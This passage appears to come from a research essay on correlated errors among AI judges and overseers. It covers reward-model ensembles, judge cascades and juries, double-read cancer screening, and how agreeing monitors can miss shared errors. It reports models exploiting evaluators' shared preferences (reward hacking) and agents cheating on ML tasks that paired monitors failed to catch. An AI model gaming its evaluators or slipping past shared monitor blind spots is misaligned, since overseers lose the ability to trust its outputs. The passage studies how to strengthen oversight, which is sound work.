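Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less hopeful conclusion. The mean usually matched or nearly matched the best rule, and the minimum was generally worse. How the evaluators differed mattered more than the choice of rule. On one summarising task, answers chosen by a single evaluator beat the model's ordinary answers 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five evaluators that shared their initial training, and to 90% with five whose initial training was separate.

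Even separately trained evaluators shared some preferences that training could exploit. A model trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, while only 8% of the answers that people had preferred were lists. A model trained to write good summaries made them twice as long, and one trained to be factual left out numbers. None of the rules for combining verdicts can correct preferences that the evaluators share.

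More recent evidence also gives no good reason to replace the mean. Afrin and Shihab had five evaluators choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each, and the best single evaluator for 9. These differences could easily be due to chance, especially since a weak model wrote the answers and only about 37% of the problems had a correct one among the 32. Using five evaluators instead of one did help, by 2.8 percentage points when averaged over all the evaluators and groups.

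### Juries and cascades

A jury pools the verdicts of several judges on every case. A cascade is cheaper, because one judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive judge. The cascade can be more accurate than the second judge alone only if the first judge is right about some cases that the second would get wrong.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether that happens. The first judges were Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that return only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The second judges were three ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. All five graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded.

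On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three language models had given the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A cascade would keep these errors because the first judge is confident, and passing the cases on would seldom have helped.

Some of the "errors" are debatable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on cases graded by several people, 62 were on cases where those people disagreed. The judges may also share a reasonable reading of grading instructions that left out some of the human graders' conventions. Human disagreement can't explain the errors that the judges repeated on cases where the graders all agreed, and the researchers couldn't tell the other possible causes apart.

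The cascades improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. These cascades used cheaper language models, but more expensive ones didn't change the conclusion. Juries did no better, and none clearly beat the best judge. On most of the tests, though, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost.

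### What does silence mean?

Sending disagreements to a human works well for errors that the overseers don't share. Breast cancer screening, where two radiologists often read each mammogram separately, offers evidence from outside AI. In one British unit, Robinson and Johnston (2024, *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*) counted 815 women whose two readings disagreed. Doctors discussed these cases and recalled 312 women for more tests, which found 40 cancers.

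*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, which covers 487,118 screenings in Norway, shows both the value and the limits of reviewing only the cases where overseers disagree. The two readers had disagreed on 23% of the 3,024 cancers found at screening. Another 911 cancers were found between screenings, and in 735 of those (80.7%) both readers had cleared the earlier screening. Some of these tumours were probably too small to see at the time, so not all 735 were mistakes, but a system that reviews only disagreements would not have checked any of them.

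The risk of cancer was lower when both readers passed a case. The study's figures imply that cancer appeared at or after screening in about 0.8% of all cases, and between screenings in at least 0.15% of those that both readers passed. The readers' agreement is useful evidence, but much weaker than it would be if two good readers never missed the same tumour.

AI overseers can also agree on a wrong verdict. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used two language models to judge whether AI agents had cheated on machine learning tasks, and the models agreed on 93.6% of the runs. People then checked a small sample. In 23 of the sampled cases, the two models agreed and the human verdict was clear, but the models matched the human verdict in only 18. The error rate across all runs must be lower, because the sample was deliberately made up of mostly difficult cases. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, a second probe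 disagreed with the better probe on only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

For overseers A and B, the probability of harm after both accept is 0.006% if their errors are independent and 0.05% if their errors overlap fully. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for letting an output through is a 0.01% probability of harm, so acceptance by both is enough if their errors are independent but not if they overlap fully. When nobody knows the overlap, the developer has a range of probabilities and needs a decision rule that works with ranges, such as maximin.

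The number of disagreements can also be misleading. A and B disagree on about 955 of 10,000 outputs if their errors are independent, but on only 5 if their errors fully overlap. A developer might take that drop as a sign that the overseers had improved, although joint misses would have risen tenfold.

The only way to find shared misses is to check some of the cases on which the overseers agree. Gorbett and colleagues found that it helps to start with the least confident verdicts. On average, 10.2% of the claims that both probes accepted were false, compared with 23.2% in the least confident tenth. A separate program trained to recognise shared errors did better with one type of probe, but it lost much of its advantage on unfamiliar kinds of claim. Reviewing only the least confident verdicts would miss errors that an overseer makes with high confidence, as Jev did, so the review should also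 include some agreed cases chosen at random.
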